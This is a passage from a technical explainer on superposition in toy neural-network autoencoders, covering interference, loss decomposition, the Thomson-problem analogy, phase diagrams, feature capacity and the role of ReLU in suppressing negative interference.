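The penalty does not let the model represent extra features. If a principal direction has a total squared variation of σ² in the dataset and the penalty has strength λ, the best model scales the input along that direction by 1 − λ/σ² and drops the direction once λ reaches σ². For example, with σ² = 4 and λ = 1, the output along that direction is 75% of the input.

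The penalty affects how to measure interference. It ties the readout to the encoder, so overlaps between encoder directions directly determine the crosstalk. Without the penalty, a separate decoder can sometimes undo the overlap and prevent crosstalk, as with the earlier pair at 60 degrees.

### One linear map that reads thousands of features

Garg and colleagues proved that the number of features a linear map can read from a layer can grow exponentially with the layer's width, which seems to contradict the claim that linear readouts gain nothing from superposition. In their theorem, one fixed linear map must read every feature to within ε on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. The exponential growth holds for fixed k and ε.

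Their construction is simple. Each feature direction has m random entries, all either 1/√m or −1/√m, and the readout is tied. In a wide enough layer, every overlap is likely to be smaller than ε/k. At most k features contribute crosstalk, so the total stays below ε even if all the contributions have the same sign. The proof shows that a width of

m = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 active features, an error of at most 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 18,400 dimensions for 10,000 features, which is worse than one dimension each. But it gives only about 25,800 for a million features.

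Separate readouts do not remove the nearly quadratic dependence on k, but they do allow feature directions to be almost parallel to one another. Garg and colleagues constructed an example in which the readout directions are also almost parallel to one another, and the readings are still accurate. Accurate readings require only that each readout direction be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. But if all the vectors have length 1 and the permitted error goes to zero, each feature must be written and read along the same direction, nearly perpendicular to all the others.

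The theorem and the rank argument measure error differently. Suppose 10,000 features have random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions, and one feature is active with the value 1. That feature's readout is 1. The other 9,999 readouts should be zero but have a typical size of √(1/1,000), or about 0.03, and the largest is usually around 0.12. Each readout is therefore quite accurate, and a threshold of 0.5 easily identifies the active feature.

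But the squares of the false readings sum to 9,999/1,000, or about 10, while the squared signal is 1. The squared error across all 10,000 features is therefore about ten times that of an output of all zeros. Scaling the readouts by 1/11, the best factor here, reduces the total error to 0.91. A model that gives 1,000 features their own dimensions and drops the rest has an average error of 0.9 on the same kind of input, because the active feature is one of the dropped ones nine times out of ten. With k active features of equal size, the signal and the expected crosstalk both grow in proportion to k, so the comparison does not change.

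A footnote in the web version of *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same distinction. Interference in the linear model is the sum of the squared overlaps, whereas compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, often uses the largest overlap. Which measure matters depends on how the network uses the hidden vector. A neuron in the next layer that uses only one feature receives an error of about 0.03, but a loss that scores every output adds up all 10,000 errors.

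An experiment with a different loss confirms how much this result depends on counting errors on absent features. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein (2025) trained a linear model with 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and every other feature was present with probability 0.95 at a value of at most 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target.

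They then activated each feature alone. The active feature's output was the largest for 31 of the 100 features, and for more than 50 when training examples contained only the target. So a linear model can put dozens of features in a plane if training doesn't penalize false readings on absent features.

Commenters objected that ignoring absent features makes the task unrealistically easy, and that the original claim concerned only full reconstruction. Roe and Goldstein largely agreed about the scope and noted that choosing which output to score acts as a hidden nonlinearity. They had spent about 30 hours on the work and said their confidence was low. But their result fits the arithmetic, because their loss leaves out the false readings that make up most of the squared error in the 10,000-feature example.

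A ReLU does not substantially increase the number of features that a single layer of readouts can distinguish on every sparse input. Garg and colleagues proved that, for features that are either present or absent, the required width remains nearly quadratic in k even when each readout has a bias and an increasing activation function. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can work with a much smaller width, roughly proportional to k log(n/k), but it needs far more computation than a ReLU layer. A ReLU helps an autoencoder because it can set thousands of small false readings to zero, and those readings account for nearly all of the error in the example with 10,000 features.

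## Splitting the loss into feature benefit and interference

The toy autoencoder's loss is the sum of two competing terms, one that falls as the model represents more features and one that rises as their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues start with this split in the linear model, then look at what changes when the output passes through a ReLU.

### The linear loss

In the linear model, the output for feature j is |w_j|² x_j plus the crosstalk Σ_{i≠j} (w_j · w_i) x_i. For independent features with mean 0 and equal variance, products of different features average out as before, so up to a constant factor the loss is

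L ∝ Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j · w_i)²

This is the objective from Saxe and colleagues' work on linear networks, with a tied readout, importance weights and a target strength of 1 for every feature.

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum "feature benefit", although it measures the loss from failing to represent features. Each feature adds I_i to the loss if its direction has length 0 and nothing if it has length 1. Lengths above 1 also add to the loss, because the model then overstates the feature's value.

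The second sum is interference. It weights each term by I_j, the importance of the feature whose readout the interference distorts, so an overlap between features i and j adds a total of (I_i + I_j)(w_i · w_j)² to the loss. An unimportant feature that shares a dimension with an important one therefore still adds a lot to the loss, which is why the most important features are the last to share dimensions.

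For equally important features, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, write the same loss as a saving compared with storing nothing. Up to the factor p and the average squared value of an active feature, the saving is

Σ_i (2|w_i|² − |w_i|⁴) − Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

A feature of length 1 with its own dimension reduces the loss by 1. Two features of length 1 in an antipodal pair reduce it by 2, but their interference adds 2 back, so the linear model's loss is the same as if it had stored neither. The net reduction can never exceed m, which is consistent with the limit on linear autoencoders.

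### Grouping inputs by the number of active features

With a ReLU, this calculation breaks down because the function acts on the whole sum of signal and crosstalk. Elhage and colleagues instead sort the inputs by how many features are active. If L_k is the average loss on inputs with exactly k active features, then

L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + [n(n − 1)/2] p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + …

The weights are binomial probabilities. The original formula has no binomial coefficients because its L_k sums the loss over all patterns with k active features instead of averaging it.

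On an input with no active features, the output for feature i is ReLU(b_i) and the correct answer is 0. So

L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)²

which only penalizes positive biases. A dropped feature does best with a positive bias of p/2, its average value, but at p = 0.01 this reduces the loss on that feature by less than 1%. Guo and colleagues found that the biases of dropped features usually ended up negative instead. Once such a bias is below zero, the output stays at zero and training has no slope to follow back up.

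If only feature i is active, its own readout contains no crosstalk, while every other readout contains crosstalk from feature i alone. Averaging over the n choices of active feature gives

L_1 = (1/n) { Σ_i I_i E[(x_i − ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + b_i))²] + Σ_{i≠j} I_j E[ReLU((w_j · w_i) x_i + b_j)²] }

where E is the average over values of x_i between 0 and 1. The first sum is again feature benefit and the second is again interference.

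Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out these averages exactly for equally important features. With zero biases, the result is

L_1 = (1/3n) { Σ_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(w_j · w_i)² }

This loss differs from the linear loss only in the constant and the ReLU applied to the overlap. Because of the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

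Elhage and colleagues simplify L_1 by setting x_i = 1, which gives the same expression without the factor of 1/3 when the biases are zero. With negative biases, this shortcut is less accurate. For neighbouring features in a pentagon, whose overlap is 0.309, a bias of −0.1 reduces the squared false reading by 54% at x_i = 1 but by 69% when averaged over x_i, because the bias removes weaker crosstalk completely.

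### Two active features

Elhage and colleagues leave the remaining terms to the reader. If features i and j are both active, the loss is

I_i (x_i − ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i))²
+ I_j (x_j − ReLU(|w_j|² x_j + (w_i · w_j) x_i + b_j))²
+ Σ_{l≠i,j} I_l ReLU((w_l · w_i) x_i + (w_l · w_j) x_j + b_l)²

and L_2 is the average of this over all pairs and all values.

The first two lines contain crosstalk on active features, which L_1 does not have, so negative overlaps now add to the loss. If an antipodal pair has the values 0.8 and 0.5, the readouts are 0.3 and 0, so both are too low by 0.5. Each readout of such a pair is too low by the smaller of the two values. For uniform values, the average total squared error is 1/3, the same as the error from dropping one of the two active features.

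The third line covers the inactive features, where two contributions add up before the ReLU acts. Suppose there is no bias. If both active features overlap with feature l by the same positive amount a, the average squared false reading is 7a²/6, or 75% more than the sum of the two separate errors (2a²/3). If the overlaps are a and −a, the contributions partly cancel and the average is a²/12, less than the a²/3 that the positive overlap would cause alone.

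Combined crosstalk can also exceed a threshold that blocks each contribution separately. In the pentagon, a bias of −0.35 suppresses the false reading of 0.309 from one fully active neighbour, but two fully active neighbours produce a false reading of 0.618, which leaves 0.268 after the bias.

The table shows the total squared error for three equally important features in two dimensions, with no biases and directions of length 1 (or 0 for a dropped feature).

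| Arrangement, with a tied ReLU readout | L_0 | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third feature dropped | 0 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| One feature alone, two in an antipodal pair | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 120 degrees apart | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With one active feature, both overlapping arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, so L_1 is the same for both. L_2 is slightly lower for the antipodal pair. When all three features are active, the 120-degree arrangement has a higher loss than dropping a feature.

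Some of this error occurs even when no information is lost. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the 120-degree arrangement with red, green and blue as the three features. The two hidden numbers determine any color that mixes at most two of them, so a better decoder could eliminate the L_2 error. A color with three active features can have the same hidden vector as a different color. For example, a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) has the same hidden vector as a dark red (1/3, 0, 0). An antipodal pair loses information whenever both its features are active.

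### When one active feature is a good approximation

As p approaches 0 with n fixed, nearly all inputs have at most one active feature, and L_0 and L_1 dominate the loss. Elhage and colleagues base most of their analysis on this limit. But for these terms to dominate, np, the average number of active features, must be small, not just p.

With n = 100 and p = 0.01, each feature is absent 99% of the time, yet the average input has one active feature. The probabilities are:

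- no active features: 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%
- one active feature: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%
- two active features: about 18%
- three or more: about 8%

So about 26% of inputs fall outside the approximation. The share is even higher among inputs where a given feature is active, since 63% of them have at least one other active feature. Reducing p to 0.001 lowers the overall share of inputs with more than one active feature to about 0.5%.

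However, two active features interfere with each other only if their directions overlap. Suppose the 100 features form 50 antipodal pairs, each in its own dimension. Both members of a given pair are active on 0.01% of inputs, so at least one pair has both members active on only about 0.5% of inputs. If the features instead form 20 pentagons in separate planes, at least one pentagon has two or more active features on about 2% of inputs.

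When groups of features occupy perpendicular subspaces like this, the loss is exactly the sum of the groups' losses. Each group has its own expansion, with the group's size in place of n. For a pentagon at p = 0.01, exactly one feature is active on 4.8% of inputs and two or more are active on 0.1%, so the one-feature case is about 49 times as common.

Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy models often arrange features in such groups, and suggested that this may be because interference between many features at once would lead to a high loss. Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern in autoencoders trained on artificial correlated features. In ReLU models with two or three hidden dimensions, features overlapped much as they did in linear models, but in wider ReLU models, such as those with eight dimensions, each feature overlapped with only a few others.

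Even with small groups, L_1 can fail to distinguish between two good arrangements. It is zero for antipodal pairs, so all of their loss comes from collisions, however rare. The approximation correctly predicts that the loss will be small, but it cannot rank arrangements that tie at zero.

Splitting the loss using inputs with one active feature fails completely when many features are active and the overlaps are spread widely. Guo and colleagues use 10,000 features with an average of 50 active in their experiments, so such inputs almost never occur. They therefore split the loss between active and inactive features. For n equally important features, k of them active, the loss is k times the average error on an active feature plus n − k times the average error on an inactive one. Both errors include the same bell-shaped crosstalk noise.

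Researchers found that in models wide enough to represent every feature, the loss grows roughly with the square of the average number of active features. If the weights were fixed, the L_1 term alone would make the loss grow only in proportion to that number.

Readouts can still be accurate when many features are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied features that are either present or absent, with directions that are spread almost evenly and overlap little. They proved that, with high probability, a ReLU readout with a suitable bias identifies exactly which features are active, even when the expected number of active features is on the order of m/log n.

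### The Thomson problem

The interference part of L_1 resembles a problem in physics. In 1904, J. J. Thomson asked how to place N equal charges on a sphere to minimize their total electrical energy, the sum of 1/distance over all pairs.

To get from L_1 to a problem of this kind, Elhage and colleagues assume that all features are equally important, that a fixed number of them have directions of length 1 while the rest have length 0, and that all biases are zero. The benefit term is then constant, so the model only has to place points on an m-dimensional sphere to minimize

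Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(w_i · w_j)²

Equal importance makes the charges equal, unit length keeps them on the sphere, and zero bias makes the energy of a pair depend only on the angle between its two directions. The restriction to one active feature also matters, because the terms of L_2 for inactive features contain products of two different overlaps. These products depend on three directions at once, so L_2 is not a sum of pair energies.

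The ReLU energy also differs from electrical repulsion in that two features stop interfering once they are at least 90 degrees apart, while charges repel at every distance. Three charges on a circle settle 120 degrees apart. Three features in a plane have zero energy in that arrangement, but also when two are antipodal and the third is perpendicular to them. For six points in three dimensions, both problems have the same solution, the corners of an octahedron, which form three perpendicular antipodal pairs.

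Elhage and colleagues found further similarities in a model with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. A feature in an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/2, for example. The values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedrons), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (antipodal pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8. The value 3/8 corresponds to eight features in three dimensions arranged as a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. This is the solution of the Thomson problem for eight charges, and it would be an odd coincidence if the two problems had nothing in common.

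For five charges, the solution is a triangle with one charge above it and one below. This shape consists of a triangle and a perpendicular antipodal pair, which fits the toy model's features being at 2/3 and 1/2 instead of all five being at 3/5.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues point out that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large overlapping group instead of many small shapes, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

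Assuming zero bias is also a serious restriction. For six features in a plane with exactly one active, a regular hexagon with unit lengths and no biases has a loss of 0.167. Storing four features as two perpendicular antipodal pairs and dropping the other two gives 0.111. But when Chen and colleagues allowed the lengths and biases to adjust, the hexagon's loss was only 0.048. The Thomson analogy may therefore help predict how a given number of features will spread out, but it is a poor guide to how many a model should store.

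It also doesn't provide ready-made solutions for large models. According to *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations with a Search Pipeline* (2026), mathematicians have proved the best arrangement for only a few small values of N, and the number of local minima appears to grow exponentially with N. Training toy models can run into similar trouble even with very few features. To get clean pentagons in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

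## When sharing a dimension pays

The smallest model in which a feature can be either stored or dropped has two features and one hidden dimension. It can use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or store both as an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1. With a ReLU readout, the pair produces errors only when both features are active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected loss from storing both grows with p², while the expected loss from dropping one grows roughly with p.

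### Two on-or-off features

Shi and colleagues work through an example with two equally important features, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so there are only four possible inputs. The model can store both features in one dimension as h = x_1 − x_2 and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), or it can store feature 1 exactly and always output 0 for feature 2.

| x_1, x_2 | Probability | h | Output of the pair | Squared error, pair | Squared error, feature 2 dropped |
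|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

When the two features share a dimension, the expected error is 2p². Dropping feature 2 instead gives an expected error of p(1 − p) + p² = p. Sharing is therefore better when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without feature 2.

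This comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature, because a bias would let the model output the feature's average value, p, instead of 0. The error is then the feature's variance, p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when 2p² < p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives 2p < 1 − p, so the threshold falls to 1/3.

However, the pair can use biases too. Suppose both biases are b, with b at most 1/2, and both directions have squared length 1 − b. When only one feature is active, its readout is (1 − b) + b = 1. The other is ReLU(2b − 1) = 0, so both are still exact. When h = 0, both outputs are b, and the best b is the probability that both features are active given that h = 0:

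b = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The total error becomes 2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is below p(1 − p), the error from dropping a feature, for every p under 1/2. At p = 1/3, for example, b is 0.2 and the two errors are 0.178 and 0.222. So the threshold of 1/3 applies only if we allow a bias for the dropped feature but not for the pair.

### Values between 0 and 1

With the toy model's uniform values, the pair has an average total squared error of 1/3 when both features are active, so it costs p²/3. Dropping a feature and outputting its mean costs its variance, p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is better when

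p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4

Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, so p < 4/7, or about 0.57. The threshold is higher than for on-or-off features because a collision usually leaves part of the larger value intact, whereas two features with the value 1 cancel completely.

If the lengths and biases can vary, the pair is better than dropping a feature at every p below 1. Without a ReLU, a pair with weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and a bias of p/2 on each output has the same error as dropping a feature. But some of its outputs are negative, and the true values never are, so adding a ReLU moves those outputs closer to the true values. The gain is slight when p is close to 1.

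### The linear ceiling

A linear readout can't explain more than half the variance of either feature in the pair, however sparse the features are. Let V be the variance of each feature. The covariance of x_1 with h = x_1 − x_2 is V, and the variance of h is 2V. The best linear readout therefore has

R² = V² / (V × 2V) = 1/2

and V, the only quantity that depends on p, cancels.

For on-or-off features, the plain ReLU readout has an error of p² per feature, so its R² is

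1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This equals 1/2 at p = 1/3, where sharing the dimension does only as well as dropping one feature and outputting its mean. It rises to 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, because a ReLU might recover it almost perfectly.

### Unequal importance and phase diagrams

Now let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I, with uniform values again. Each feature in the pair has an expected squared error of p²/6, so the pair costs (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 costs I(p/3 − p²/4), and dropping feature 1 costs p/3 − p²/4. The pair is the best of these three options when

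2p/(4 − 5p) < I < (4 − 5p)/(2p)

| Activation probability | Feature 2 dropped if I is below | Feature 2 gets the dimension if I is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

Above p = 4/7 the range for sharing disappears, and the more important feature takes the dimension.

Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three outcomes with trained models in a phase diagram. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the activation probability of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They made a second diagram by calculating which of the three fixed arrangements had the lowest loss. Both diagrams had separate regions where the second feature was dropped, shared the dimension or occupied it alone, with mostly sharp boundaries between them.

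The calculated boundaries are sharp because the loss curves of different arrangements cross. For equal importance, the pair and the single feature both have a loss of 0.109 at p = 4/7. As p rises past that point, the best weights jump from (1, −1) to (1, 0), and the slope of the lowest loss with respect to p falls from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call a change with such a kink first-order.

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the third feature and compared four arrangements. The model could drop the third feature, drop one of the others, put the third in the same dimension as one of the others, or put the other two in one dimension and give the third its own. They left out the arrangement in which all three directions overlap.

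With three features and two dimensions, if the third feature is less important than the others but worth storing, it should share a dimension with one of them, because errors on it matter less. Once it is the most important, it should have its own dimension, since the other two can share the remaining one or one of them can be dropped. With only two features and one dimension, an important feature may have to share, because giving it the whole dimension means dropping the other feature.

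### McGrath's exact calculation

Comparing fixed arrangements of weights can miss better weights between them. Tom McGrath of DeepMind addressed this in his comment on *Toy Models of Superposition* by calculating the expected loss for every pair of weights in a model with two features, one dimension and no biases. He treated the inputs where a feature is zero as separate point masses in the distribution. He replaced each ReLU by restricting the integral to inputs where its argument is positive, which leaves only integrals of polynomials.

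The calculation revealed an arrangement missing from the phase diagrams. McGrath called it the "confused feature" regime. Both weights are about 0.71, and each output is the average of the two values. The same arrangement suits a linear model without a bias.

For equally important features, the confused arrangement has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, so the confused arrangement is always better than dropping one. It also has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7. This is the same threshold as before because the confused arrangement has the same loss as dropping a feature and outputting that feature's mean. If the pair's lengths can vary, the threshold rises only slightly, to 0.58.

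McGrath found that the change between antipodal and confused weights is abrupt, but that the best weights can also change smoothly with sparsity. He used this to explain a blurry region in the trained phase diagram where the three outcomes meet. Both kinds of change can occur for the same feature. When features are very rare and there are no biases, dropping the second feature minimizes the loss until its importance reaches about 0.43p. Its best weight then jumps from zero to a magnitude of about 0.59, and grows smoothly to 0.92 as its importance rises to p.

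### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extended this kind of comparison to many features by treating the hidden dimensions as a budget. Their measure of a feature's share, its capacity C_i, is the same quantity as D_i, the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies:

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and 0 for a dropped feature.

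For independent features of equal variance, C_i is also the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied linear readout. That explains why the capacities sum to at most m:

1. The best linear readout of feature i has an R² of at least C_i, because it does at least as well as the tied readout.
2. The R² values of the best linear readouts sum to at most m, as the argument about linear autoencoders showed.
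3. The capacities therefore also sum to at most m.

Ivanov and colleagues give a short proof with the same structure in matrix form.

The sum can be lower than m. For example, three unit directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane have capacities of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.67, a total of 1.83. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the sum reaches m only when the features divide into groups in perpendicular subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly over its subspace. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsity from 0 to 99%, and the capacities summed to approximately m throughout. The small deviations were largest at high sparsity.

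Capacity describes the geometry of the directions, so it does not determine how accurately a ReLU recovers the features. In the antipodal pair, each feature has a capacity of 1/2 at every p, but a ReLU recovers the features almost perfectly when they are rare.

If extra capacity never increases the loss, a model should use all m dimensions, and what remains is how to divide them. The answer depends on marginal benefit, the fall in loss per unit of extra capacity for a feature. If feature A has a higher marginal benefit than feature B, moving a little capacity from B to A lowers the loss. At the optimum, no such move helps, so there is a common level λ for which:

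- every feature with a capacity between 0 and 1 has a marginal benefit of exactly λ
- a feature with a full dimension has a marginal benefit of at least λ
- a dropped feature would gain at most λ from its first bit of capacity

Features can stably share a dimension only if capacity has diminishing returns. If the marginal benefit grows as a feature gains capacity, each shift of capacity towards that feature makes the next shift more worthwhile, so every feature ends up with either a full dimension or nothing. This rule holds for any measure of capacity, provided that more capacity never hurts and each permitted division of capacity is achievable with some set of weights.

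### The kurtosis condition

Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a model that computes a sum of squares. The target is a single number, Σ a_i x_i², where a_i measures the importance of feature i. The model has m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and its output is the total plus a bias. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

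(κ − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − a_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average squared value. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for distributions with rare, large values.

The two sums are again feature benefit and interference, but sparsity now changes their ratio. Interference in this model comes from products x_i x_j, which are zero unless both features are active. There is no alternating interference for a nonlinearity to filter out. Every feature has variance 1, so the average square of these products is 1 at any sparsity, while the weight on feature benefit, κ − 1, rises as the features become rarer.

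At the optimum, a feature shares dimensions if

2λ/(κ − 1) < a_i < λ

Features above this range get a full dimension and features below it get none. The range exists only if κ is greater than 3. If κ is less than 3, returns increase, and the m most important features get one dimension each. If κ is exactly 3, equally important features can divide the dimensions in any way without changing the loss.

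Take a feature that is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise has a normally distributed value. For the feature to have variance 1, the normal value must have variance 1/p. Its average fourth power is then 3/p², and the feature is active with probability p, so

κ = p × 3/p² = 3/p

κ exceeds 3 whenever p is below 1. At p = 0.1, κ is 30, and features share a dimension if their importance is between 0.07λ and λ. At p = 0.01, the lower limit drops to 0.007λ.

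Sparsity alone does not guarantee a kurtosis above 3. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform between −a and a, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 only when p is below 0.6. If its active values are always 1 or −1, the kurtosis is 1/p, so p must be below 1/3. A feature that is always active can also have a kurtosis above 3 if its distribution has heavy enough tails. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a kurtosis of 6.

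### Other losses and the limits of training

The kurtosis condition does not carry over to the ReLU autoencoder. A feature that is active 90% of the time with uniform values between 0 and 1 has a kurtosis of about 1.7 once its mean is subtracted. Such features would never share a dimension in the quadratic model, but two of them do slightly better sharing one in the ReLU autoencoder if the lengths and biases can vary.

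The models also differ in when an important feature gets its own dimension. With six features and three neurons, a feature gets its own dimension under the formulas by Scherlis and colleagues if it is more than 2.5 times as important as each of the other five, even when all six are extremely sparse. When they trained ReLU autoencoders of the same size, a feature could still share dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions. One likely reason is that giving a feature its own dimension leaves only two dimensions for the other five in the smaller model, but four in the larger one. Capacity also stayed close to 1/2 over a wide region of the ReLU diagram, where features form antipodal pairs, but varied smoothly in the quadratic model.

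The gain from sharing also depends on the activation function. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied autoencoders without biases that raise the readout to an odd power, using sparse features with symmetric values. They proved that when the power is three, the features are very sparse, and there are more than m³ of them, the best overlapping arrangement reduces the loss in proportion to pm³, compared with pm without overlap. Changing which errors count can have an equally large effect. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, this change let even a linear model pack dozens of features into a plane.

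With many features, the abrupt changes in the small phase diagrams can become gradual overall. In the 10,000-feature models trained by Guo and colleagues, each feature was either nearly dropped or stored at about the same length as the other stored features, but the number of stored features rose continuously as the hidden layer widened. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while the loss from crosstalk on a stored feature falls as the width grows. The two losses become comparable when the width m is roughly proportional to k log(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. When some features were more common than others, the models tended to store the common ones first and needed a greater width to store them all.

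All these calculations identify the best weights, which training may not find. McGrath found that the loss for two features can have two separate minima, and that near a boundary, training may reach the better one from a much smaller range of starting weights. A phase diagram made from trained models can therefore show a boundary in a different place from where the best weights change. Discarding the worst of ten runs, as Elhage and colleagues did, helps little if most runs settle in the worse minimum.

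## Positive and negative interference under ReLU

An antipodal pair works well under a ReLU because its two features overlap negatively. When one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference on absent features but lets positive interference through as a false reading.

Suppose two on-or-off features have directions of length 1 and no biases, and each is active independently with probability p. If their overlap is a positive number a, each active feature adds a to the other's readout, whether or not the other is active, and the expected total squared error is 2a²p. If the overlap is −a, the ReLU removes the error unless both features are active, so the expected error is 2a²p². Changing the overlap from positive to negative therefore multiplies the error by p, which is a hundredfold reduction for features that are active 1% of the time.

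### Three directions at 120 degrees

Three unit directions at 120 degrees in a plane have pairwise dot products of −0.5, so when only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly, whatever its value. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show what a ReLU can and cannot recover.

With more features active, the readout of the first is

x_1 − (x_2 + x_3)/2

which is 1.5 times the difference between x_1 and the average of all three values. The output therefore depends only on how far each feature is above the average.

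| Feature values | Readouts before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An absent feature never appears present, but the readout for active features is too low, and a weak feature can disappear when a strong one is also active. When all three features have the same value, their directions add to zero, so the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish these two inputs, and the error grows without limit as the shared value increases.

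Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as what remains of three perpendicular directions after removing the direction (1, 1, 1), which represents all three features being equally active. They argue that this is the best direction to give up when features are equally important and sparse. At p = 0.1, all three features are active on only one input in a thousand.

The same construction works in any number of dimensions m, giving a regular simplex of m + 1 directions with an overlap of −1/m between every pair. In ten dimensions, when two features are active with value 1, the model outputs 0.9 for each, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. The errors are smaller because the model stores only one more feature than it has dimensions.

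### Where negative interference has a cost

Elhage and colleagues call negative interference "free" when only one feature is active, but it causes an error when the feature that receives it is active too, as the table shows. The ReLU keeps that error from exceeding the feature's own value, because the reading cannot fall below zero, but it does not limit the error from positive interference.

The advantage also depends on features being nonnegative. If feature j has the value −0.8 and overlaps with feature i by −0.5, the product is +0.4, which passes through the ReLU as a false reading. If positive and negative values are equally likely, overlaps of either sign cause the same expected error on an absent feature. A ReLU output also can't be negative, so the toy model could not reproduce negative values. One way around this is to split a signed feature into two nonnegative ones, its positive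 and negative parts. These are never active together, so an antipodal pair stores them exactly. But that pair uses both ends of the dimension, leaving no room for a second feature.

The sign of a single overlap matters less when many features are active. In the 10,000-feature models that Guo and colleagues trained, the crosstalk on an absent feature is a sum of around 50 contributions of both signs, whose average is about zero. A ReLU without a bias removes only the negative half of this bell-shaped noise, which halves the average squared false reading.

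### How many directions can avoid positive overlap

A model could avoid false readings of this kind by making every overlap zero or negative, but only for a limited number of features. Casazza, Tran and Tremain (2019), in *Regular two-distance sets*, prove that an m-dimensional space has room for at most m + 1 directions whose inner products are all negative. If some can also be zero, the limit is 2m. Rudra and Kundu (2007), in *Lecture 17*, give a short proof of the second limit:

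1. Choose one direction, u, and remove from every other direction its component along u. The remainders lie in a space with one dimension fewer.
2. The inner product of two remainders is the inner product of the original directions minus the product of their components along u. Neither component is positive, so their product is not negative. The inner products of the remainders therefore still cannot be positive.
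3. At most one remainder is zero. If two were, both original directions would point exactly opposite to u, and their inner product would be positive.
4. Setting aside u and at most one other direction therefore reduces the dimension by one. Repeating this m times accounts for at most 2m directions.

Placing one antipodal pair along every axis gives 2m directions, which is the limit, and a regular simplex gives m + 1. Combining smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces, such as a triangle and an antipodal pair, also avoids positive overlap. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this combination with "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in the triangle and "heads" and "tails" in the pair.

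With more than 2m features, at least one pair has a positive overlap. In a plane, the closest two of n directions are at most 360/n degrees apart. The table covers evenly spaced directions. Its last column is the share of the squared error on absent features that a ReLU removes when one feature is active and there are no biases.

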